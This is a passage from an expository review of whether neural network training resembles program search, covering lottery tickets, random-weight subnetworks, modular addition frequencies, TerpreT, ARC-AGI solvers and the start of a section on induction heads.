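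Peleg and Hein had used very few examples and Yang and colleagues had used many, so Pakman and colleagues set out to measure what happens in between. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, and therefore $2^{75958}$ possible settings. They wanted to know how many of these settings had each combination of training and test accuracy.

Their method takes a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Let $g$ be the current estimate of how many settings share a given pair of accuracies. The walk accepts a move from one pair to another with probability

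$$\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{g(\text{old pair})}{g(\text{new pair})}\right)$$

and raises the estimate for whichever pair it is at. This pushes the walk away from pairs it has visited often. When it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates reflect the true proportions. For the smallest network and 600 examples, this took 304 hours.

The table gives test accuracy for that network on MNIST with all ten digits. The figure for random networks is the most common accuracy among those that fit every training example. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training examples at every step.

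| Training examples | Random | SGD | Full-batch | Random errors per SGD error | Random errors per full-batch error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The gap between random networks and those trained with SGD fell from 27.4 to 6.7 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues found a generally similar trend for three network designs and for a second dataset, of clothing images, though in some cases the gap grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples. They conclude that the training method matters most when data is scarce and that the network's design matters more as the amount of data grows.

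This is a plausible way to reconcile the earlier studies, but the evidence for it is weaker than the falling gap suggests. The gap in percentage points must shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. Measured by the ratio of errors, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent grew, since random networks made 1.7 times as many errors when both methods had 30 examples and 2.2 times as many when both had 600.

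The networks were also small, and each weight could take only two values, while ordinary networks have continuous weights. Even 600 examples is a small sample of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Pakman and colleagues found that random networks improved with width, unlike Peleg and Hein's, and attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets.

### What a match would show

If later work finds that, with enough data, trained networks and random fits agree closely, we would learn which functions training favours. That agreement alone wouldn't show whether training builds those functions step by step or searches through candidates because, as noted earlier, a step-by-step process can produce the same frequencies as random draws.

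Mingard and colleagues describe an example from biology. An RNA molecule is a chain that folds into a shape, and many different chains fold into the same shape. Evolution changes chains by small mutations, so each new chain inherits most of the old one. Even so, the shapes found in nature are roughly those that random chains would produce most often, and their frequencies resemble those from random sampling, because small random changes tend to reach common shapes first.

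A match would also not show how much computation each method needs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a preprint of the Nature Communications paper, note that random sampling is much less efficient than SGD even though the two agree closely on which functions they find. Random sampling would need $10^{800}$ draws where SGD needs an ordinary training run, so something in the training process has to account for the difference. Simplicity bias alone can't, because random sampling benefits from the same bias.

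Two networks that give the same outputs may not run the same program. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic through AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with networks sampled from high-volume regions. After both kinds were made to memorize some noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75 per cent. The weights of the trained and sampled networks evidently differed in ways that the original test could not detect.

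Training and random draws can also give completely different results. SGD can find a sparse parity over many bits, which random weights almost never express. Conversely, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* proposes that grokking is delayed because gradient methods get stuck in memorizing solutions, even though generalizing ones fill more of the weight space. It compares this to a liquid that cools too quickly to crystallize and becomes a glass.

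### Volume that training can reach

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to build such obstacles into the theory. They propose that SGD late in training moves like a fluid seeping through porous rock, where both the size of a cavity and the passages into it matter. In the networks they measured, the weights drifted more slowly than they would in ordinary random motion, as we would expect if they were moving through narrow passages.

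Their theory uses two numbers to describe a region and how SGD spreads through it. The first, the learning coefficient $\lambda$, measures the region's size. The volume of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, so at $\epsilon=0.01$ a region with $\lambda=1$ keeps about 1 per cent of its volume and one with $\lambda=3$ keeps about a millionth. The second measures how fast the volume SGD has visited in the region grows over time.

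Together, the two numbers determine a local rate of spreading, $D$. If SGD settles down within a region, it should visit weights $w$ with a frequency proportional to

$$e^{-\gamma L(w)/D}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the downhill pull. For a suitable loss, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to $e^{-mL(w)}$ times the probability of drawing $w$ in the first place, where $m$ is the number of examples. The formulas have the same form, but $D$ varies from region to region. SGD therefore behaves like a Bayesian sampler that gives extra weight to the regions it can easily get to.

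Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks to separate two crescents of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD solutions fell in one cluster more often than they would under the posterior. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions nearly matched.

The test is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the correction's length scale by checking how well the theory fitted the SGD results. They also estimated the posterior with a noisy form of gradient descent, which moves in small steps and may have trouble reaching the same regions. The theory assumes that SGD settles into a steady state, and it does not fully cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight.

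If the theory is right, it explains why trained networks resemble random draws without matching them exactly. But the steady state doesn't depend on what happened early in training, so the theory's prediction is the same whether the network built its program part by part or in some other way.

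## Whether training selects parts that were there at the start

Training may work largely by selection, strengthening the random starting units that happen to be useful and weakening the rest. The synthesis researcher who replied to Furman thought this made networks more efficient than genetic programming. Genetic programming with a pool of 1,000 programs gets one score per program, while a network runs all its units together and gets a separate slope for every weight from one gradient calculation.

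If this view is right, an experimenter should be able to find the useful parts in the starting weights.

### Lottery tickets

Engineers have long known that they can delete 90 per cent of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. The small network that remains is hard to train from new random weights, though. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it often trains well from its old ones. Their procedure has four steps:

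1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete about 20 per cent of the weights, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values, then repeat from step 2.

Frankle and Carbin first tried this on a network with 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. With 21 per cent of the weights left, the reset network reached its best validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With 3.6 per cent left, or about 9,600 weights, it still learned as quickly as the full network and was as accurate. They call such subnetworks winning tickets.

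Both the pattern of connections and the starting weights mattered. When the researchers kept the pattern but drew new random weights, accuracy fell below the full network's once only 21 per cent of the weights remained. With the original starting weights, this didn't happen until only 2.9 per cent remained.

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. They said they had not tested this. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) also says that training resembles identifying a subnetwork that already exists, but still calls this a hypothesis.

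A winning ticket is not a finished program, however. Its weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they did not start close to their final values. The choice of which weights to keep also comes from a trained network. Specifying 3.6 per cent of 266,000 weights takes up to 60,000 bits, which can carry a lot of information about the training data. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found that tickets retrain to the same regions of weight space the full network had reached. They concluded that pruning could not have found these tickets without the earlier training.

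### Resetting to an early checkpoint

The original procedure fails on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier. The full network reaches 76.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When pruned, reset to its starting weights and retrained, it reached 73.7 per cent. The same pruning pattern with new random weights reached 73.4 per cent, and deleting weights at random gave 73.1 per cent. The original starting weights were therefore hardly better than new random ones.

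The pruned network did match the full one when the researchers reset its weights to their values from epoch 5, which was 5.5 per cent of the way through training. For two smaller image networks, resetting the weights to their values from 0.8 and 1.6 per cent of the way through was enough. Something the pruned network needs therefore seems to form early in training.

A second experiment points the same way. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, with the examples in different random orders, and then tested weights on the straight line between the two results. In the larger networks, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. But if the copies split only after the network had trained for a while, the error stayed flat. For ResNet-50 this took 20 per cent of training, and for its pruned version 5.5 per cent. The starting weights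 alone thus did not determine which solution the larger networks reached. (The two solutions might still run the same program, since the same parts could sit in different units, and averaging the weights would then scramble them.)

Resetting to the very start is sometimes possible in large networks. Maene and colleagues did it with a training method less sensitive to the order of examples. Still, *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) describes resetting to an early checkpoint as more reliable, especially in deeper networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) accepts that winning tickets exist broadly but notes that finding them before training is still impractical.

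Recent work also suggests that much of a ticket's value doesn't depend on its exact starting weights. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tested networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight. In two of the network designs, shuffling the connections within each layer or drawing new weights gave accuracy close to the winning ticket's. The number of connections in each layer therefore explained much of the ticket's success, although the original tickets were still the best in every test.

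A ticket's pattern does not usually work with a different set of random weights. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, found that it works much better if the units are first reordered to match the solution the new network is heading for. The pattern seems to describe a set of roles, and which unit fills each role depends on the starting weights.

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied what gives a unit its role, using an artificial task where they could measure how far each unit was from the feature it would eventually compute. Units in winning tickets started near their final features and interfered little with one another. This supports a weaker version of selection, in which the starting network contains rough precursors that training must still turn into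 working parts.

### Subnetworks of random weights

One can also pick out a subnetwork without changing any weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, froze a network's random weights and gave each connection a score. The network used only the connections with the highest scores in each layer. Training changed the score $s_{uv}$ of the connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$ by

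$$s_{uv}\leftarrow s_{uv}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

where $I_v$ is the total input to $v$, $Z_u$ is the output of $u$, $w_{uv}$ is the frozen weight and $\alpha$ is the step size. The score rises when the connection pushes the input of $v$ in the direction that lowers the loss.

This method selected 20.6 million weights from a random network of 69 million, and the selected weights reached 73.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. A trained network with 21.8 million weights reached the same accuracy, while training all 69 million reached 78.1 per cent. There are about $10^{18{,}000{,}000}$ ways to keep 30 per cent of 69 million connections, and the method found a good one in 100 passes through the data. Scoring parts in parallel can therefore take far less computation than testing whole candidates.

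In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved that such subnetworks must exist. For any target network with weights of limited size, a sufficiently wide random network of twice the depth almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. The proof copies the target one weight at a time. Copying a unit with 100 inputs to within 0.1 requires random connections close to each of the 100 weights. Each candidate has very roughly a one in a thousand chance of being close enough, so a few thousand candidates per weight should be plenty.

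According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), later work greatly reduced the required width. The improved proof approximates each target weight with a sum of several random weights. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, so at least one subset usually has a sum very close to the target. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the theorem to transformers. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of these subnetworks as settled and presents a method that finds them reliably, using about as much compute as ordinary training.

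These results support selection less strongly than they seem to, because the parts that the proofs select are single connections. If 50 selected connections together form a wheel detector, then selecting them built the detector, even though every connection was there at the start. The scoring method can also build detectors by selecting connections. A connection's score depends on what the units around it currently compute, so the method could first select connections that make an edge detector and later select others that use it.

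If training selects whole units rather than constructing them, those units must already be useful at the start. Malach and colleagues proved that keeping or deleting whole units in a network with one hidden layer is no more powerful than leaving the hidden units random and training only the output weights. Earlier work had shown that, as the number of inputs grows, approximating even a single ordinary unit with chosen weights this way requires exponentially many random units or exponentially large output weights. Training must therefore change what the units compute, at least for some simple targets.

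The subnetwork may also exist without any method being able to find it. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork for every possible dataset.

### Predicting the frequencies in modular addition

The networks that learned modular addition with waves allow a more direct test of selection. Many frequencies would work, so researchers can test whether the starting weights predict which ones a network will use.

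Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained networks that represent each number by a list of adjustable values. The lists start out random, and the researchers measured how strongly each frequency was present in them before training. They took ten sets of starting lists and trained 50 networks from each set, redrawing the other weights and the training data every time. Three to five frequencies typically remained at the end. The correlation between a frequency's starting strength and how often it survived was 0.85.

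They also changed the starting strengths directly. A frequency they made much stronger than the others survived nearly every time, and one they made much weaker rarely did. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that the starting strength affects the outcome.

The prediction is still imperfect. When the researchers made two frequencies strong and all others almost zero, the strongest always survived, but training sometimes revived a frequency from near zero. A classifier that used each frequency's starting strength and early growth sorted survivors from non-survivors with 83.8 per cent accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sample survived. With a modulus of 59 there are 29 frequencies, so if three to five survive, a classifier that always predicted failure would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time.

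He and colleagues explain why a small head start matters so much. In each unit of their two-layer network, every frequency has a strength $a$ in the incoming weights, a strength $b$ in the outgoing weights, and a mismatch $D$ between the positions of the two waves. Early in training, these follow

$$\frac{da}{dt}\approx 2p\,ab\cos D,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}\approx p\,a^2\cos D$$

where $p$ is the modulus. Strong waves grow faster, and so do waves whose positions match. Once they match, growth is roughly proportional to the square of the current strength. If two waves start at strengths 1 and 1.2, then by the time the first has reached 5, the second has reached 30.

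Each frequency's equations don't involve the other frequencies, so training scores them all separately and in parallel, as selection requires. He et al. proved that if all the waves in a unit start at equal strength, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate. The proof assumes very small starting weights and units that square their inputs, but their experiments with ordinary units showed the same pattern.

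But random starting weights contain every frequency, because any list of 23 numbers is a constant plus a sum of 11 waves. They also contain the ingredients of every useless pattern. A unit needs its incoming and outgoing waves to match to do its part of the addition, and at the start they usually don't. Training makes them match, so it selects a frequency from the starting weights and then builds the working unit around it.

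### What selection can and cannot explain

Selection, like construction, takes little compute only if each part lowers the error by itself. One gradient, computed over enough examples, can then identify which of 1,000 units to keep, even though there are $2^{1000}$ possible subsets. Modular addition meets this condition. Ding and colleagues found that a trained network needs about three frequencies to bring its loss close to zero, but each one alone gives the correct answer the highest score, though only by a small margin.

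Sparse parity over ten bits does not meet this condition, because the product of only some of the relevant bits has no correlation with the label. Even if a network started with both halves of the full product, comparing each half with the label would not show that it was useful. The halves could get a training signal only through later units that already combined them, at least roughly.

Selection explains well how starting weights affect the frequencies in modular addition, and it explains some results of small lottery-ticket experiments. It may also explain why sparse-parity runs with the same starting weights finished at similar times, although in that case extra width should have sped up typical runs more than it did.

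The idea that training selects parts that were there at the start works less well when a later part depends on an earlier one. In the transformer that Wang and colleagues analysed, the second layer received essentially no gradient until the first had learned single hops, so training could not have selected useful second-layer parts at the start, even if some had been there. The case of the 16-bit parity that Michaud and colleagues studied is less clear. Training on the four small parities might have helped select units that already responded to the right bits, but a random network is very unlikely to contain a unit that computes the whole 16-bit product, so training still had to combine the results of the small parities.

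If training selects the early parts and then builds on them, the starting weights should predict the early parts much better than the late ones. The modular addition experiments can't test this, because their frequencies work in parallel and none depends on another forming first.

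## Gradient descent and program search on the same problems

In a few experiments, researchers have given the same task to gradient descent and to a method that searches explicitly for programs, which allows a comparison of what each one solves and the resources it uses.

### Turning a program into probabilities

*TerpreT* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to compare gradient descent and program search on the same problems. TerpreT is a language for describing programs with blanks in them, where each blank is a choice from a short list, such as which operation to apply or where to store the result. Gradient descent and other kinds of solver can all work from the same description.

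Gradient descent can't change a discrete choice slightly, so TerpreT replaces each choice with a set of probabilities. Option $j$ gets an adjustable number $m_j$ and the probability

$$p_j=\frac{e^{m_j}}{\sum_i e^{m_i}}$$

Suppose the blank is a logic gate that could be AND, OR, XOR, NOT (which flips the first input) or a plain copy of the first input. At the start, each has a probability of 0.2. On the inputs 1 and 0, three of the five (OR, XOR and copy) output 1, so the blended gate outputs 1 with probability 0.6. If the correct answer is 1, the loss is $-\ln 0.6\approx0.51$, and gradient descent raises the probabilities of those three options. A second example, in which 1 and 1 should give 0, raises the probabilities of XOR and NOT. XOR gains the most because it is the only option that is right on both examples.

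In a longer program, the blended output of one gate becomes the input of the next, and the loss measures how far the final output is from the correct one. When the probabilities converge to a single program that fits all the examples, the loss is zero. Computer scientists call this arrangement a differentiable interpreter.

Gaunt and colleagues compared gradient descent with three other methods: Z3, a general constraint solver; Sketch, a program synthesis system built on constraint solving; and a method that used linear programming. They set twelve tasks across four kinds of machine, with at most 16 examples per task. They ran each of the other methods once per task, for up to four hours. They ran gradient descent from 20 random starts with standard settings and, on most tasks, another 2,400 times with varied settings. The table shows six of the tasks.

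| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent, success with best settings | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert a tape (Turing machine) | 10⁴ | 100% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Binary decrement (Turing machine) | 10⁹ | 25% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Full adder (logic circuit) | 10¹³ | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Two-bit adder (logic circuit) | 10²² | 0% | 174 s | 355 s |
| Access (assembly code) | 10¹³ | 90% | 10.5 s | 3.8 s |
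| List-K (assembly code) | 10²⁹ | 0% | Timed out | 16.8 s |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 and linear programming solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six. Even on the easiest task, a typical successful run of gradient descent took over a minute.

The full adder adds one column, as in school addition, taking three bits and returning two. Its circuit has five gates, and each gate has five possible types, four sources for each of its two inputs and four places to put the result. That makes $320^5$, or about 3.4 × 10¹², circuits. Testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly an hour, and the two-bit adder would take about 300,000 years. The constraint solvers took seconds for the full adder and minutes for the two-bit adder because they can exclude many programs at once. So gradient descent did worse here than search by deduction, which is much faster than enumeration.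 But none of the methods, including the solvers, could find a program to merge two sorted lists, even in 40 hours.

### Dead ends

Gaunt and colleagues built a simple problem to see why gradient descent fails. In a ring of $K$ unknown bits, the first bit is fixed at 0 and every bit must equal its neighbours, so the answer is all zeros.

From a random start, some stretches of the ring drift towards 0 and others towards 1. Consider a bit between a neighbour that has settled at 0 and another that has settled at 1. If $p$ is its probability of being 1, its share of the loss is

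$$-\ln(1-p)-\ln p$$

which is lowest at $p=\tfrac12$. The bit stays there, agreeing halfway with both sides, and neither neighbour has any reason to move. There are at least $2^{(K-1)/2}$ such resting points, or about 10¹⁹ for 128 bits. Plain gradient descent succeeded in 53 per cent of runs with 8 bits, 14 per cent with 16, and none with 32. The best settings, which included adding noise to the gradient, worked for up to 64 bits but never for 128. The other methods solve this problem easily.

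This failure differs from the one in sparse parity, where a partial answer does not lower the loss. Here each matching pair of neighbours lowers it, but the learner builds correct-looking pieces in different places, and they turn out not to fit together. Incremental construction therefore works only if the pieces fit together as well as lowering the loss individually.

Longer programs are harder to learn because correct early instructions get too little credit. For example, a program might read a position from memory, fetch the number stored there and write it to the output. If the last instruction is wrong, the output is wrong even if the first two are right. The blended version gives the first instruction credit only in proportion to the probability of the right instructions after it. In a longer program, with nine options per instruction and seven more instructions to get right, that probability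 starts at about one in five million. The many wrong programs in the blend may also push the first instruction toward a different option.

Gaunt and colleagues tried hand-made sequences of easier problems for two of the hard tasks and saw no improvement, although easier versions of the task had helped the networks trained on composed permutations. They note that tasks this small leave little room for an easier version.

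### Do spare parts explain the difference?

Large neural networks have far more weights than a solution needs, while TerpreT's full adder had only as many gates and wires as the smallest solution. Gaunt and colleagues tested whether adding gates and wires, which each store one bit, would help. They first tried building a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Gradient descent succeeded from 36 per cent of random starts with the minimum of two gates and two wires, and from 60 per cent with three of each.

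They then varied the size of the full adder, with 20 random starts for each combination. The third column below shows how many independent numbers gradient descent can adjust. The gradient descent times allow for failed runs.

| Wires | Gates | Adjustable numbers | Success | Gradient descent | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 65 | 0% | – | 4 s |
| 4 | 30 | 390 | 0% | – | 27 s |
| 20 | 5 | 305 | 0% | – | 19 s |
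| 8 | 30 | 750 | 45% | 18 min | 92 s |
| 20 | 30 | 1,830 | 25% | 64 min | 6 min |

Redundancy helps gradient descent but usually slows Sketch down. The number of adjustable values can't explain the benefit, because having 390 of them didn't help when there were only four wires. Extra gates probably need extra wires to hold their results without overwriting something useful. With enough gates and wires, a dead end can become a saddle, which training can escape. The loss curves for the larger NAND problem fit this explanation, since they flattened more often and then kept falling.

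Sketch was still at least seven times faster at every size where gradient descent succeeded, so redundancy doesn't explain the whole gap. These circuits are tiny compared with modern networks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the trend continues to millions of gates.

A neural network might help gradient descent for reasons other than its size. An earlier system, the Neural Random-Access Machine, reportedly solved problems that TerpreT's gradient descent could not. It used a neural network to choose operations and ran every instruction at every step. Gaunt and colleagues speculated that this design let several partial solutions develop at once without interfering with each other, but they did not test the idea.

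### Guessing the weights of recurrent networks

Random search can also beat training when the network is small. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in its units. In the 1990s, researchers developed elaborate methods for training these networks to remember information over hundreds of steps, because the gradient tends to fade as it passes back through the sequence. In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) tried guess and check on the standard test problems. They kept drawing all the weights at random between −100 and 100 until the network classified 100 training sequences correctly, then tested it on 100 new ones.

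On one problem, the network had to tell whether a sequence of 500 to 600 items contained an odd or even number of 1s. Guessing took 2,906 attempts on average, or 250 with a different pattern of connections. Simulated annealing, a more careful form of random search, had earlier taken about 810,000 trials on sequences of at most 50 items. A simpler memory task took six guesses, compared with 1,600 trials for earlier methods. For the simplest of a set of small formal languages, guessing took 182 attempts, while researchers who had trained networks on it reported needing at least 23,000 sequences. Attempts and sequences are different units, since checking one guess can take several sequences. The guessed networks classified at least 99 per cent of the test sequences correctly.

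This parity problem has a short program, even though it covers more than 500 bits and looks much harder than sparse parity. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so the program needs only one bit of memory that flips whenever a 1 arrives. A few weights can express it, and their exact values hardly matter. The simpler memory task had only three adjustable numbers, and getting their signs right was almost enough, which leaves eight combinations of signs to try.

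Guessing did much worse when the problem needed precise weights. Parity with noisy inputs took 41,400 guesses, and a trained statistical model was much faster. Recognizing a pattern of three values at the start of a sequence took about 68,000 guesses, compared with 2,900 for a training method. Extra units also slowed guessing on all three formal languages, in one case by a factor of twelve, whereas extra parts had helped gradient descent in TerpreT.

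In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) called tasks "trivial" if random search solves them quickly. They used the random search result to argue for harder tests, and introduced one that their gradient-trained network could solve but random search could not solve quickly. The random search results therefore reflect how common good weight settings were in the old benchmarks more than how well random search works as a way to learn. Schmidhuber also developed a version of random search that favours networks with short descriptions, an approach similar to Levin search.

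### Abstract puzzles

Researchers have repeatedly tried both gradient descent and program search on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the solver gets two attempts. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder rules.

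Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, turned the search for a program directly into gradient descent. Their system, CompressARC, starts a new network with 76,000 weights for every puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. The aim is to find a short program that prints the known grids, in the hope that a short program will also fill in the missing one correctly. Searching for the shortest program is infeasible, so they fix most of the program in advance and minimize an estimate of the length of the rest:

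$$L=\text{bits to specify the network's input}+\text{bits to correct its output}$$

Both terms change smoothly with the network's settings. CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. Greg Kamradt's brute-force search over rules, which uses no neural network, had scored 40 per cent on a different set of puzzles from the same benchmark.

Liao and Gu also followed one puzzle during training. In this puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps, the network drew the dividing lines. After 200, it filled the areas between them with blobs of colour, and by step 350 most boxes had the right colour for their direction. At the end, the network's input still encoded the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions. This looks like incremental construction,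 because the final solution kept an early part that had lowered the error.

However, this is only one run, which Liao and Gu call lucky. In some repeats, training removed one of the four pieces of stored information that the solution needs, and the network then usually failed to recover the correct answer. Liao and Gu didn't block the lines to see whether the colours would still form.

CompressARC provides another test of redundancy. Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard image network, on the same puzzles, one at a time, and it solved 0.75 per cent of them. Training a network on the examples is therefore not enough to find the rule. Liao and Gu designed CompressARC to favour short descriptions and to treat rotations and swapped colours alike, and they built in operations that suit the puzzles, such as shifting a grid by one pixel. Much of the narrowing of the program space therefore happened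 before gradient descent began.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a program search with no neural network on ARC-AGI-2. Their 2026 system, AlexNot, evolves programs that compress the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. The table compares it with systems that rely on gradient descent during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the Tiny Recursive Model and for NVARC, which won the 2025 contest by continuing to train a network on each new task. The 67-cent transformer comes from Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*.

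| System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Stated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Gradient descent on one puzzle | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle |
| Vakde's transformer | Gradient descent on all puzzles | 44% | 7% | 67 cents in total |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Gradient descent, 7 million weights | 45% | 8% | – |
| AlexNot | Program search | – | 13.3% | 30 processor-seconds per puzzle |
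| NVARC | Pretraining, then training on each task | – | 24.0% | 20 cents per puzzle |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. The difference in cost is more striking, since AlexNot's $0.000035 per puzzle is less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost. Case and Danger then combined the two systems and scored 31.5 per cent on the contest leaderboard, so the search evidently found some answers that the network missed.

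A more controlled comparison, described in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same problems, some to write a Python program and others to predict the output grid directly. The networks that wrote programs did better at precise calculation and at combining several concepts, while those that predicted the grid did better on vaguer visual concepts. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) also found that a network-guided program search composed new solutions better than extra training on each task did.

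### Networks that propose programs

The program writers that Li and colleagues tested were networks trained by gradient descent. This way of combining gradient descent with program search goes back to *DeepCoder*, which several of the TerpreT researchers built after gradient descent had done worse than other methods in their comparison. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a differentiable interpreter starts from scratch on every problem. They instead trained a network on many generated programs. Given five input-output examples, the network predicted which of 34 functions the hidden program used, and an ordinary enumerative search tried the most likely functions first.

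The gain can be large because search time grows so quickly with the number of functions. If the time for a five-step program grows as the fifth power of that number, cutting the list from 34 functions to 8 makes the search about 1,400 times faster. In the main experiment, the unaided search took 8,181 seconds to solve a fifth of the problems, while the guided search took 9. The advantage shrank on harder problems. A network that wrote the whole program itself was competitive only on programs of one or two steps.

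Current language models can write much longer programs, and the search now often works on complete candidates. These systems still guess and check, but training has shaped the distribution they guess from, so correct programs can be common enough to find. Most also let the model learn from failures, so they are no longer strictly enumerating programs. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq in which the model writes code for a puzzle, and the system runs it, checks it and fixes the errors. Chollet and colleagues report that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. They also describe a system by Eric Pang that builds a library of reusable pieces as it searches, much as Solomonoff had suggested.

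By December 2026, such methods had nearly solved the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles and that the best reached 91.25 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours. In this entry, several copies of a language model independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and a further step inspects and revises their answers.

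These scores don't show that the models discover every rule from scratch. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code without being told it, which suggests it had seen many such puzzles in training. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to play unfamiliar games without being told the rules. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on the public games by itself and 95 per cent with this procedure. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from writing and testing programs.

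Language models can do well on the kind of small, rigid program that gradient descent failed to find in TerpreT. TIS-100 is a puzzle game in which players write code for twelve tiny processors, with two registers and up to fifteen lines each. In Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 language models had 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle to write a working program and improve it, and the game checked the results. On 18 of 55 puzzles, they found 133 trade-offs between speed and size that beat what players had found in ten years, though human players improved on most of these within days. Gradient descent had trained the models' billions of weights beforehand, but the models found the programs by repeatedly proposing and testing candidates.

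## The order in which language models acquire circuits and skills

Language models are far larger than the networks in the controlled experiments, and nobody knows in advance which program they should learn. Researchers therefore identify circuits and skills in the trained model, then look for them in checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

The results can support claims that part A appeared before skill B (order), that the trained model relies on A when it performs B (use), or that B would have come late or not at all without A (dependence). Removing A from a trained model can show only use, so testing dependence requires blocking or supplying A during training. Most of the evidence from language models is about order.

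### The induction head

The most closely studied circuit continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Clarissa Dalloway" once and "Clarissa" comes up again, the circuit raises the probability the model assigns to "Dalloway" as the next word, even if the name never appeared in the training data.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the induction circuit needs two of them in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so in "Clarissa Dalloway", "Dalloway" carries the record "comes after Clarissa". When "Clarissa" appears again, an induction head in the later layer compares it with these records, finds the match at "Dalloway", and copies that word to the output.

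In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly, in a narrow window of training. In the same window, the models became better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task or pattern from the input without changing their weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major part in all kinds of in-context learning, not just literal copying.

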